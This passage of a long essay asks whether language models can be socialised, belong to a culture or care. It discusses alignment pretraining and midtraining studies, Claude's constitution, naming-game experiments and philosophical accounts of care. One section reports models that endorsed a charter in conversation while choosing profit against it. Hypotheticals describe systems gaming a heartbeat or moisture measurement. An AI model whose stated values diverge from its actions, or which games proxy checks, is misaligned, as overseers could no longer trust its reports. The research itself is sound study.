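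Collins regards post-training as an attempt to supply the missing stage afterwards. Developers act as surrogate parents when they pay people to rank replies or label toxic text, and when they train a model not to explain how to build a bomb. He considers this a return to the old AI of hand-written rules, because people are again inserting their judgements from outside. The comparison is loose, since ratings adjust a network's parameters and don't become readable rules. His better point is that when adults correct children, the corrections build on a sense of truth and consistency that the children already have.

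He thinks machines could be socialised, but suggests that somebody would have to bring one up in an ordinary family, as researchers once tried with the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The machine would need to understand speech and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child, and in 2024 he wrote that this no longer seemed out of reach. Many models now accept speech and images, but developers still train them on enormous collections of material rather than on one household's talk.

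### The newborn who can read

Collins thinks missing socialisation would be enough to explain why models make things up, even if they were conscious. He imagines a human baby, miraculously born able to read, whose only introduction to the world is the internet. The baby is conscious, but nobody has told it what to read or whom to believe, and Collins thinks it would also fail to form a stable picture of the world. The thought experiment is his answer to the obvious objection that models make things up because they aren't conscious and don't understand what they write, so their upbringing has nothing to do with it.

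If he is right about the baby, consciousness is not *sufficient* for a moral sense. But the thought experiment cannot rule out that a model might need both consciousness and a good upbringing to have one.

The miracle also raises a difficulty, because to understand "the rattle is blue" the baby must already know what the words mean, and in Collins's account people learn that from their families. He also writes that "learning language is learning to tell the truth", so a baby who understood the internet would already have the first building block of a moral sense. If the baby could only recognise letters, it would not have learned language.

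The same difficulty applies to models, which Collins grants are brilliantly fluent. Either they have learned something about truth along with the language, or a language can be learned without learning to tell the truth. He presumably accepts the second, but this weakens his account of children. He can't object simply that models have *only* language, because he believes people can learn a great deal about a practice through talk alone.

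### Is there a stable core in the text?

Collins says that on the internet "there is no stability, no constancy and no truth". Writers rarely disagree about what to call a rattle, though his description may fit arguments about politics. One of his own examples is the world's highest mountain, which nearly every writer says is Everest. He accepts that models learn good English because almost all the writers they learn from are fluent. By the same reasoning, models should also learn the many ordinary facts that almost all writers agree on.

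ChatGPT's training data probably contained too little about Collins's publications, so it invented a book with a plausible title. Disagreement between sources doesn't explain this error either, since there is no reason to think anyone had written that the book existed. A well-brought-up person who didn't know the answer would say so. Collins may therefore be right that the training had failed to teach honesty, but wrong about the reason.

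He also describes a model as calculating probabilities from all the opinions it finds, as though it blended them. But a model will predict the next sentence badly if it treats a flat-earth forum and a geography textbook alike. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning what different groups say, which is a fair part of Collins's cauliflower. It does not give the model a place in any of those groups, because predicting the forum correctly counts as much as predicting the textbook correctly.

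This seems to be the most defensible version of his argument. A child grows up in one family, among particular neighbours, and has to work to understand anyone else. But a model can imitate many groups before it has any settled position of its own. Ziaei's results are consistent with this, since Llama's survey answers varied widely after pretraining and much less once post-training began.

Developers can also choose the text a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score, a measure of bad behaviour, from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

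So what a model reads early in training can have effects that later correction doesn't remove, much as Collins would expect of a childhood. But he argues that better socialisation is narrower, and Tice and colleagues got their improvement by adding good examples without excluding the rest of the internet. They also studied how AI systems should behave, which is only a small part of any culture.

A more direct test of Collins's idea would train two models on the same documents in different orders. One would start with simple, consistent descriptions of everyday things and move on to internet arguments later, while the other would get all the documents shuffled together. If the first model were more truthful, or kept its values better when later training pushed against them, that would be good evidence that models need something like a primary stage.

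### Teaching a charter

Parents also explain what they expect and why. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined whether documents about a set of principles can serve the same purpose for a model. The models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

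The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. A model with roughly 110 billion parameters that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter for profit. After this training, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

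The upbringing may be stronger than that result suggests, because the other 98% of the examples were consistent with both motives. Of the examples that could distinguish between them, all 164 favoured profit and none favoured the charter. The effect was smaller in the other direction. A model trained on texts about profit chose it 92% of the time, and this fell to 46% after the same number of examples favouring the charter. Both motives still weakened when training included equal numbers of examples for each side.

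A second experiment tested whether models could learn rules missing from their training examples, which now always followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven rules. On the other two rules, reading the charter documents raised the large model's compliance from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. Both models gained less when the documents described those two rules without stories of dispatchers applying them. This fits Dreyfus's view that people who can state a rule still need examples to learn when it applies.

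In conversation, the models that had started choosing profit still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment with a different training method, a model often used ideas from the charter in its written reasoning, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then chose profit.

Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. The charter was also fictional, so nothing else in the models' training data supported it. Honesty and kindness might survive conflicting examples better, because people praise them in a huge amount of ordinary writing.

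### A constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a long document about the character and values it wants its models to have. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic training data and to rank replies. Claude therefore learns from examples based on the principles as well as from the principles themselves.

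Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, mostly prefer good judgement to fixed rules. They worry, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps the person it is talking to. They compare Anthropic's role to a parent's, but note that the company has far more influence than a parent and a commercial interest in how the model turns out.

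The constitution does part of the job that Collins gives to parents. It comes from a small group of people and, unlike the internet, gives one consistent account of what matters. Askell and Carlsmith use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in it because they expect Claude to draw on human concepts it has already learned from its training text. Collins thinks people acquire the most basic of these concepts in the family. If Claude can recognise dishonesty in a situation that its training never covered, then it acquired a working concept of honesty without a family.

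Askell and Carlsmith also suspect that merely imposed values are brittle, and hope that Claude will come to endorse its values as its own. The aim is reasonable, but success would be hard to check. In the trading-ship experiments, the models kept endorsing their charter after they had stopped following it, so a model's agreement in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do.

Someone also has to decide what the upbringing should contain. In an interview in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, said that one reader had noticed Claude avoiding religion when people talk about grief. Many religious people would find it helpful if Claude acknowledged that their tradition might matter to them. Avoiding the subject is a custom of only some groups, though it can seem neutral to a secular professional. Claude seems to have picked it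 up without anyone intending it.

The people who commented on the constitution included philosophers, legal scholars and two Catholic priests. Askell hopes to consult the major religious and political groups in the United States, and then people in other countries. Collins worries that the wealthy founders of AI companies currently make such decisions. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down who holds the power to shape AI behaviour. Parents are unelected too, but one family's odd ideas affect a few children, who also have teachers and neighbours, while one AI company's choices affect millions of conversations.

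### Frozen in time

An upbringing continues after childhood, because people keep adjusting to those around them. Collins noticed that ChatGPT's training had stopped in 2021 and that it retained nothing from a conversation once it ended. This puzzled him, because he thinks the great advantage of neural networks over hand-written rules is that they can keep up with a changing society. When a referee objected that newer models update themselves continually, Collins replied that he would need to know how they do this.

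Today's systems do it in several ways, though none is quite what the referee described. Many chatbots can search the web, and some save notes about a user and reread them in later conversations. Developers also release new versions trained on newer text. Searches and notes give the model new material to work with but don't change its parameters.

That is often good enough. An Iranian who has lived abroad for twenty years can follow the news from home, but on her first visit back she may still be surprised by what people now wear or joke about, because nobody thought to report it. Models have a similar weakness. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models how everyday norms had changed over two decades, and three did no better than chance at identifying the direction of change.

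Forgetting has more serious consequences for an upbringing. When a parent corrects a child on Monday, the child may behave differently on Tuesday. Askell told Valentine that she feels a bit bad that Claude can't remember their interactions and knows only what the internet contains about her. If she spent an hour explaining tact to Claude, it would make no difference to the next person's conversation unless somebody used the explanation as training data. Saved notes would help with one user, but a child who learns tact from her mother also uses it with strangers.

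### Twenty-four players and ten letters

Even if a model doesn't join a human community the way a child does, it might still form one with other models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a very simple version of this. They made 24 copies of the same model and repeatedly paired them at random. Each copy picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

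All four models tested reached agreement across the whole population, although no one rewarded them for it. Three did so by about the fifteenth round, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. All three Llama models in the study have 70 billion parameters, so the number of parameters can't explain why Llama 2 was slower. Populations of up to 200 also settled on a single name.

The groups developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. In one version with only two names, Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, no different from chance. By the third round this had risen to 56.3%, and the copies had started to react differently to mirror-image experiences. A copy that failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while a copy that failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences build up as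 the copies keep meeting one another, so testing a single copy at the start would not have revealed them.

The researchers then added copies that always used a rival name. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the models, the required share ranged from 2% to 67%. The 2% was one copy in a population of 48.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have been repeating what they had read. The naming game is well known in social science, so a model that recognised it could reproduce the expected convergence. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked described itself as playing against one partner. The best strategy in that case is to stick with the first name that works. If every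 pair did that, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. A minority would also be unable to overturn the result if the models were following a remembered script.

This convincingly answers the claim that the models had memorised the outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome was very social. Reaching a shared convention takes very little understanding, since the simple agents in the standard mathematical version of the game converge in much the same way just by storing names and keeping the ones that work.

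The game does offer a small example of what Collins means by knowledge that belongs to a group. The agreed letter was not in the models' training, and a newcomer would probably learn it within a few rounds, since copies that failed to match nearly always switched. But no copy could resent another for using the wrong letter or tell a newcomer which letter the group used. In the accounts of norms by Bicchieri and by Brennan and his co-authors, people expect things of one another and hold one another to account, and losing 50 points is a weak substitute for that. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest moving on from letters to norms about matters such as gender and race.

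### Print, markets and Peter Rabbit

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, would reject the comparison with a child. They argue that a large model, like writing, print and libraries, is a way for people to use information that other people have gathered. In their view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's replies.

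Farrell and colleagues add that models also reorganise information, as markets and bureaucracies do. A price reduces many facts about supply and demand to one number, which a buyer can use without knowing any of those facts. Similarly, a model produces a simplified but useful summary of an enormous body of writing. Chatbots seem like agents because people find agents easier to think about, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

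Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, explains the term more precisely in a 2025 post. Culture always passes from mind to mind through something outside the mind, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology changes how this happens, as printing did. He and Henry Farrell repeat the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and say that people who expect large models to grow into agents with their own motives misunderstand what kind of thing a model is.

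This view supports Denning's conclusion for a different reason. Farrell and colleagues say that scaling will not turn a model into an intelligent agent, just as enlarging a library will not turn it into a reader. Their view also explains some of the measurements well. They expect models to be most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare. Models performed this way on Amharic proverbs, and the same pattern may be why they make 90 societies look more alike than they are.

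The view is less convincing as an account of what models can do. Farrell and colleagues list abilities that agents have and libraries lack, such as acting on a changing world and revising their picture of it as evidence comes in. They wrote in early 2025 that AI systems were very far from having these abilities. Since then, developers have used models for long tasks in which the models try an approach, detect that it has failed and try another. A printed book can't do this or pass for a Finn in conversation.

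Someone can pass on a culture and also belong to it, as a grandmother does when she teaches a child the respectful word for "orange". So showing that models transmit culture doesn't prove that they don't belong to it. For that, Farrell and colleagues also rely on the claim that people can form new beliefs, values and goals of their own, while a model only samples text. Whether this is still true of current models is partly an empirical question, which better comparisons with print or markets won't answer.

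## Can a language model care about anything?

Farrell and colleagues doubt that a model can form goals of its own. Even a model that did might not care whether it reached them. People who belong to a culture do care how things go in it, as the distracted Iranian guest does once she realises she has accepted too soon. Several critics think caring is the basic difference between people and computers, which would mean that a model could learn every custom without belonging to any culture.

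### What Heidegger meant by care

In everyday English, caring means being fond of someone or looking after them. Martin Heidegger used "care" (*Sorge* in German) in *Being and Time* (1927) for something more basic, which he argued cannot be derived from willing, wishing or having urges. For example, a person can wish for a promotion only because money, work or other people's respect already matters to her.

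The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* traces caring to the fact that who a person is, unlike what a stone is, stays open. She can be a mother, a poet or a conservative. She can take responsibility for her choices or just do what people generally do, and she can decide not to go on living. Her own existence is therefore at stake for her, and her other concerns come from this one. Moods reveal how things matter to her. When she is frightened, for example, she sees a dog as a threat and a door as a way out.

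The American philosopher John Haugeland, a student of Dreyfus, turned this into a criticism of machines. "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn," he wrote in 1979, a line Rousse quotes in *Language, Technology, & Care* (2025). Haugeland was writing about language, which he thought a system could not understand unless things mattered to it. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, takes "giving a damn" to include the capacity for taking responsibility as well as care. On this reading, a program without care doesn't understand anything, so engineers couldn't add care to a program that already understands language.

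That is a very strong claim, and it is hard to connect to anything models fail to do, since they translate and summarise well without any agreed sign of caring. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between reckoning, which machines do superbly, and judgement. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his description of judgement as "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Many people fall short of that in everyday life. Haugeland's complaint is more promising, though, as an account of *belonging* to a culture.

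### Care among the critics

Denning and Rousse made care the first topic of their Communications of the ACM column. They say that people show what they care about by taking a stand and sticking to it, with others, over a long time. They write that machines "do not and cannot care." They support "do not" better than "cannot", because they point out that machines have no bodies or concerns but don't explain why care needs a body.

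Rousse (2025) suggests in *Care at the Edge of Automation* that our propensity to care is "likely grounded in our fundamental fragility and interdependence" as social, mortal and biological beings. People get ill, need one another and die, so they can't be indifferent to how things turn out.

He also argues that people cannot properly look after what matters to them while trying to optimise it. A friendship goes wrong when one friend manages it as a series of transactions. In his talk on language and care, Rousse describes values as abstractions from caring, and warns that people forget this and serve the abstraction instead. His example is Amazon, whose commitment to customer satisfaction produced dangerous and humiliating conditions for its workers. Post-training carries a similar risk, because it optimises a score that is only a proxy for what the raters cared about.

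By July 2026 Rousse was calling AI an "indifferent intelligence". In *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026), he grants that AI is extraordinarily powerful at answering questions about *how* to do something, but says it never asks why the thing is worth doing.

Winograd has come to the same view. In his October 2025 talk *What's up with AI* (Winograd, 2025), he showed a list of ten supposed differences between humans and computers, including consciousness, intelligence, belief and desire, then showed it again with care added. On a later slide, he calls "life with intrinsic uncertainty" the foundation of care. Uncertainty alone can't be enough, because a program that forecasts the weather also deals with uncertainty. Winograd presumably means that people don't know how their own lives will go, which again ties care to having something at stake.

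### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the argument formally, but their reasons come to this:

1. To belong to a culture, one must care how things go in it.
2. Caring requires having something at stake.
3. Only a being with a vulnerable life has anything at stake.
4. A language model has no vulnerable life.
5. Making a model larger does not give it one.

If all five are true, no language model belongs to a culture, whatever its size. This argument has an advantage over the one about the unstated background, because it doesn't depend on how much of a culture gets into the training text.

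The claim that members must care should be weakened to say that they must care about something other members can affect, which need not be the culture's norms. Many people follow customs without caring about them, and Rousse himself notes that doing "what one does" can become automatic and lose touch with what people care about. A bored teenager who thinks *taarof* is ridiculous still belongs to his family's culture. His relatives can hold him to the custom because he cares about something they can affect, even if it is only being left in peace.

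It is also unclear whose stake is meant. A dying mother may care about her daughter's exams next summer, though nothing that happens then can help or harm the mother. The mathematician David Spivak allows for such cases in *Who cares about a computation* (2026). He says that to care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to stay faithful to that possibility even when one's goals and measurements turn out to be wrong. The stake can therefore lie in the daughter's future, as long as it makes a difference to the mother now.

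### Must the stakes be biological?

This is the weakest step in the argument. Spivak gives a good account of why living things care so insistently. Neglecting your health or a friend in need bothers you, and you can usually stop that feeling only by changing something in the world. Organisms that could easily switch such signals off did not survive. This explains how animals came to care, but it doesn't show that nothing else could. Rousse says only that care is "likely" grounded in our fragility, and he is talking about human care.

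Heidegger offers surprisingly little support here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished the death that matters in his philosophy from "perishing", the breakdown of an organism. Scholars disagree about what he meant by death, but in one interpretation it is the collapse of the projects and roles through which someone understands herself, and a person can live through it. For example, a violinist who goes deaf may lose the career through which she understood herself. Heidegger also left open whether non-human beings could exist in the way we do.

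Caring doesn't obviously require mortality either. Homer's readers easily understand why Thetis, an immortal goddess, grieves that her son Achilles will die young. She can lose him even though she can't die herself. A poem can't prove that such a being is possible, but the fact that readers understand her grief suggests that being mortal isn't part of what we mean by caring.

Vulnerability isn't enough either. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting its own wax, and a draught can end it, but nobody thinks the flame cares. A model is vulnerable in the same sense, since someone could erase its parameters, but erasure doesn't seem to matter to the model. Its developer can keep backups, run thousands of copies at once and end a conversation without changing any parameters, so it is hard to say what would lose something: the stored file, one running copy, or the character a user has been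 talking to. The critics are probably right that present models have nothing at stake, but the reason is not simply that models aren't alive.

### Are goals enough?

Even if stakes needn't be biological, pursuing a goal isn't enough for a system to care about anything. A thermostat works towards 20 degrees but doesn't care whether the room is cold. Rousse prefers Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips. The AI pursues its goal very effectively but cannot ask why anyone would want so many paperclips.

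Spivak gives the example of a computer that has to look after a patient, where success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a machine that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared would realise that the measurement no longer showed whether the patient was alive, and would rush to the bedside.

A current language model would probably not fall for this trick, because its training data includes a great deal about what heartbeats are for. Spivak could reply that training has merely given it a better objective, and that someone who cares can discover that *any* objective is wrong. We can test for this ability without settling what care is. For example, researchers could have an agent look after a greenhouse and let the moisture sensor fail in a way that the agent's instructions don't mention. They could then see whether the agent keeps reporting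 healthy soil or investigates the brown leaves in the photographs.

Spivak finds that language models in 2026 do poor work unless he keeps checking on them. When a session fails and he gives up, the unfinished project keeps bothering him until he returns to it, whereas the model returns only when he calls it. He compares a computer to a wire that conducts current from a battery elsewhere. A developer can schedule an agent to return to a project every morning, but on Spivak's view the care would still be the developer's.

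This comparison may also rule out caring in humans, since people got their concerns from evolution and their parents, among other things. Spivak considers that humans, too, may only conduct care. So a model can't be disqualified from caring just because somebody else supplied its goal.

He thinks people will eventually invent machines that care, which he calls "careputers". One might look after the servers it runs on. In his view, the servers' decay would have to bother the machine, and accurately tracking their condition would not be enough. Repairing the servers would also have to be an easier way for the machine to stop being bothered than silencing the alarm. He admits that he doesn't know how to specify this.

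Caring takes more than pursuing a goal. A machine would show most of the outward signs of care if it corrected its own goals for the sake of the thing it looked after, gave up other things for it and returned to it unprompted. People will disagree about whether the machine must also feel something. Current models offer much weaker evidence, such as stated preferences that are consistent with each other. That consistency doesn't show that the models mind whether they get what they say they prefer.

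The answer also affects the premise about size. If care requires a living body, extra parameters are irrelevant. But if care is a way of being organised, training might produce it in a large network without anyone intending it, as training has produced other abilities. There is no good evidence that this has happened, but the critics can't rule it out just by pointing out that a bigger network is still a network.

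### A promise to help on Saturday

Suppose Leila is moving house and asks a friend for help. "I'll be there at nine on Saturday with the van," he says.

A model can easily predict these words, but predicting a promise is not the same as making one, even when the prediction is about oneself. If Leila's friend had replied, "Judging by my record, there's a 70% chance that I'll turn up," he might have been accurate, but Leila would have noticed that he hadn't promised anything she could hold him to. Denning and Rousse call inference a third-person matter and commitment a first-person one.

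To keep the promise, the friend has to remember it until Saturday and get hold of a van. He also has to understand what the promise is for, which Denning and Rousse call the underlying concern. If Leila must hand over her keys at noon, he doesn't help her by arriving with the van at one, even if he has a good excuse.

If he stays in bed instead, he is answerable to Leila. She can demand an explanation and may hesitate to rely on him again. He may feel ashamed and offer to paint her kitchen.

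AI agents, models that can use tools such as a calendar or a web browser, can produce the words of a promise and can keep some promises. With saved notes and a timer, an agent could book Leila's van, check the booking on Friday and find another firm if the first one cancels. In 2024 Denning and Rousse wrote that models "cannot yet" take part in promising, partly because they couldn't carry out future actions or discern what people are really concerned about. Tools have removed much of the first obstacle for tasks that can be done online. It is harder to judge whether agents can discern people's concerns. A useful study would record what agents undertake to do over several months, how much of it they do, and how often they warn people in time when they can't.

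Agents can't yet be answerable the way Leila's friend is. If the agent forgets the van, it loses nothing that Leila could point to, and she will complain to the company. Rousse's example is a ride-sharing app, which matches a request ("pick me up") with a promise ("driver arriving"). Software sends that promise, but a driver and a company are answerable for it. An agent's promises currently work in much the same way.

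Someone could set up penalties for the agent itself, such as a deposit that goes to Leila whenever the agent lets her down. This would make relying on the agent less risky, and she might reasonably prefer it to her friend. But the penalty would be closer to insurance than to shame, unless losing the deposit mattered to the agent.

### Embodiment, participation and precariousness

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the psychologist Marek McGann (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Large Models of What*, but they start from enactive cognitive science, which explains minds by what living things do to keep themselves going. They regard language as something people do together rather than a finished thing that a large enough data set could capture, and argue that language models lack three of its features.

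- **Embodiment.** Infants learn to speak in physical games with the people who look after them. Bodies also give adults reasons to talk, and when words fail, two people can fall back on what they both see and feel.
- **Participation.** A remark is incomplete until somebody takes it up, and speakers constantly help each other along. In one study that Birhane and McGann cite, people asked for clarification about every 84 seconds.
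- **Precariousness.** A living body is always tending to fall apart and has to act to prevent it, and each act brings new risks, as when searching for food makes an animal hungrier. Conversations can fall apart too, and people can lose their standing in them.

Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the substitute words that social media users write to get past automatic filters, such as "unalive" for "dead" or "accountant" for "sex worker". People do this because the subject matters to them, and it works because others who share their experiences understand. Birhane and McGann accept that a model can swap words when a prompt leads it to, but they doubt it would do so out of a need to keep a conversation going. They add that if models had such needs, we would probably already see models steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

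Some of their evidence is out of date. They show ChatGPT losing track of a conversation in April 2023, and they ask how often a model has ever requested clarification. Current models are much better at following a long conversation, and some ask questions before they start a long task. But the argument depends on precariousness rather than on these failures, and getting better at conversation doesn't give a model anything to lose.

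The most serious reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of. A functionalist could say that care is whatever makes a system notice how something is doing, return to it after interruptions, give up other things for it and respond to reproach. If a machine had such a state, it would be arbitrary to deny that the machine cared just because it had no metabolism. Birhane and McGann write that we learn little from an Airbus about how a hummingbird flies. A functionalist can agree, but add that both fly, so a machine might care even if it does so differently from a living thing.

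They have a reasonable answer, because their idea of precariousness is also about organisation. They apply it to skills and relationships as well as to cells, and they accept that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents. They claim that *present* models aren't organised in this way. A functionalist can't refute that by pointing to fluent replies, since speaking is only a small part of what care does. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that if people produced such replies, we would assume that they wanted to help. We can explain a model's replies another way, since it learned from text by people who wanted to help and raters then rewarded it for sounding helpful.

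Functionalism gives good reason to doubt that only living things can care, but little support to the idea that today's models do. It also suggests a test. Researchers could let a model choose its own topics over many sessions, interrupt it, and see whether it returns to one of them even when this means abandoning a task it was rewarded for. If it did, and nobody could trace the habit to its post-training, Birhane and McGann would have to take the result seriously by their own standard.

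### Feeling cared for

People can feel cared for by a machine whether or not it cares. The sociologist Sherry Turkle describes an old woman whose son had chosen to stop seeing her and who felt that Paro, a robot, understood her. Turkle is certain that Paro understood nothing. She says that such machines convince people by making eye contact and doing other things that we evolved to respond to. Winograd cites a parent's account of Grem, a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside. When four-year-old Emma told Grem that she loved it, it replied, "I love you too!" Emma concluded that Grem would live with the family for ever, so they had to take good care of him.

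*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports experiments on whether adults feel heard by an AI. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The replies were labelled as coming from one or the other, not always truthfully. Participants felt more heard by the AI's replies than by those from a person, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as coming from an AI.

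Two studies from 2025 seem at first to disagree about how much it matters whether people think a reply came from an AI or a person. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments in which 556 participants read replies to other people's experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than people's, including those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them.

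The results are compatible because Ovsyannikova and her co-authors compared different texts, while Rubin and colleagues compared similar texts under different labels. A label can lower an AI reply's rating and still leave it higher than the rating of a clumsier human reply.

The work by Rubin and colleagues also shows why such ratings can't measure whether a model cares: readers can go only by the words and what they believe about their source. The label had no effect on how the AI produced its replies, so whatever the model cared about, if anything, was the same in both groups. The ratings still differed. Caring also doesn't always produce a warm reply. A crisis worker at the end of a night shift may care a great deal and write only "That sounds really hard", while a model that learned from people's ratings writes three warm paragraphs.

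Participants may have been reasonable to rate replies lower when they were labelled as AI. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feelings and caring. When a friend sits up with you until three in the morning, you learn that you matter enough for them to lose a night's sleep, which words alone can't show. A model's reply may be just as comforting to read, but it isn't evidence that anyone has given anything up.

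Companies have an interest in blurring this difference. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "care-washing", in which products sound concerned about users' wellbeing but serve a company's interest in keeping those users engaged. It recommends safeguards that can detect unhealthy attachment and crises. Outsiders can check whether a chatbot has these safeguards without deciding whether it cares about anyone.

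## Would a body or richer data change the answer?

Critics who say that models cannot care usually also say that models lack bodies. Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, wants cognitive science to focus on humans as embodied, social animals with material, cultural and technological surroundings. But a body serves several functions for a person, and engineers could give a machine some of these functions without the others.

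A body gives a child much data that nobody writes down, through sight, hearing and touch, and cameras and microphones can capture some of it. Such recordings would answer the complaint that the background is missing from a model's training text. If the recordings V contain information about the background B that the text T lacks, adding them raises the limit on what a model can learn about B, from I(B; T) to I(B; T, V).

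A body also lets a person act and be corrected by other people. Someone can learn when guests accept food by watching a hundred Iranian dinners, but if she takes a plate too early herself, she sees her own host look disappointed. Experience like this would partly answer Collins, who thinks models lack the early correction that children get in a family. It would also help answer Dreyfus's objection that people learn what is relevant by being involved in a situation.

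Finally, a body has needs, and only needs would answer the argument that belonging requires vulnerability and something at stake. Current robots have little that resembles a need. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but people don't regard this as hunger.

### What a robot violinist would show

In *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning uses the example of a virtuoso violinist to make two claims. The first is that our "performance skills in thousands of domains cannot be communicated to machines." The second is that even a robot that could imitate skilled players "cannot grasp how the musician feels", because it has no biological body.

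The violinist's inability to describe her skill doesn't establish the claim about performance, because her human pupils can't get a description from her either. They learn by watching, listening, copying her and letting her adjust their grip. The claim depends on whether a machine can also learn from demonstrations, which researchers can test.

The claim about feeling is harder to test because "grasp" has two meanings. If a robot pianist heard the violinist linger over a phrase and slowed down to match, it would have grasped something about her feelings in a practical sense, and listeners could judge how well. If grasping means having felt the same thing oneself, no performance could show it. But most of her audience have never felt what it is like to play a violin, and they still belong to her musical culture.

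Denning could reasonably reply that the audience can draw on grief and pride they have felt, while a robot may have felt nothing. But the claim would then depend on whether anything matters to the robot, which we cannot tell from its skill with a bow.

### Learning to plug in a charger

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe a current method of teaching robots from demonstrations:

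1. People steer a robot through a task many times by remote control, while the system records camera images and the robot's movements.
2. A large model that has already learned from images and text converts the camera images and a short written instruction into a long list of numbers. The researchers leave this model unchanged.
3. A smaller network, which starts out random, learns to turn those numbers into movements. For each recorded movement A, the researchers mix in random noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network learns to predict A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the movement.
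4. When the robot works alone, the network starts from pure noise and improves it in four steps. The robot carries out a short burst of movement and looks again.

Suppose a person turned the robot's wrist by 10 degrees and the noise is 2. The mixture halfway between them is 6, and the network should predict the difference, 10 − 2 = 8. Once it has learned this, it can start at 2 and add a quarter of 8 four times, moving through 4, 6 and 8 to 10. Nobody has to write rules for how to hold a plug or when to push.

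Yu and colleagues varied both the number of demonstrations and the size of the large model. The table shows the robot's percentage success rate on one set of simulated tabletop tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| 10 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| 25 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 97.6 |
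| 50 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 |

With five demonstrations, the robot with the largest model succeeded almost twice as often as the one with the smallest, but with fifty the difference was only about ten percentage points. A larger model can therefore replace many demonstrations, which suggests that bodily skill is related to what a model learns from text and pictures.

But the largest model comes from a different family than the other three, so its lead may not be due to size. Comparisons within a family show less benefit from size. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings after training, the success rate with Qwen3-VL models fell from 29.3% at 2 billion parameters to 22.8% at 32 billion. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, size made hardly any difference between models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 30 to 100 raised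 their success rates from 22–26% to 43–46%.

The researchers also tested a real two-armed robot. One arm had to pick up a phone charger and pass it to the other, which had to plug it into a power strip. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the largest model and 4 of 10 with a small one. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A smaller model trained on a lot of robot data, π0.5, succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, so training on robot data can apparently make up for most of the difference.

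These systems still fail often. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip to less familiar positions, even the best system succeeded in only 8 of 15 attempts. In a simulated two-handed assembly task with varied surroundings, no system succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

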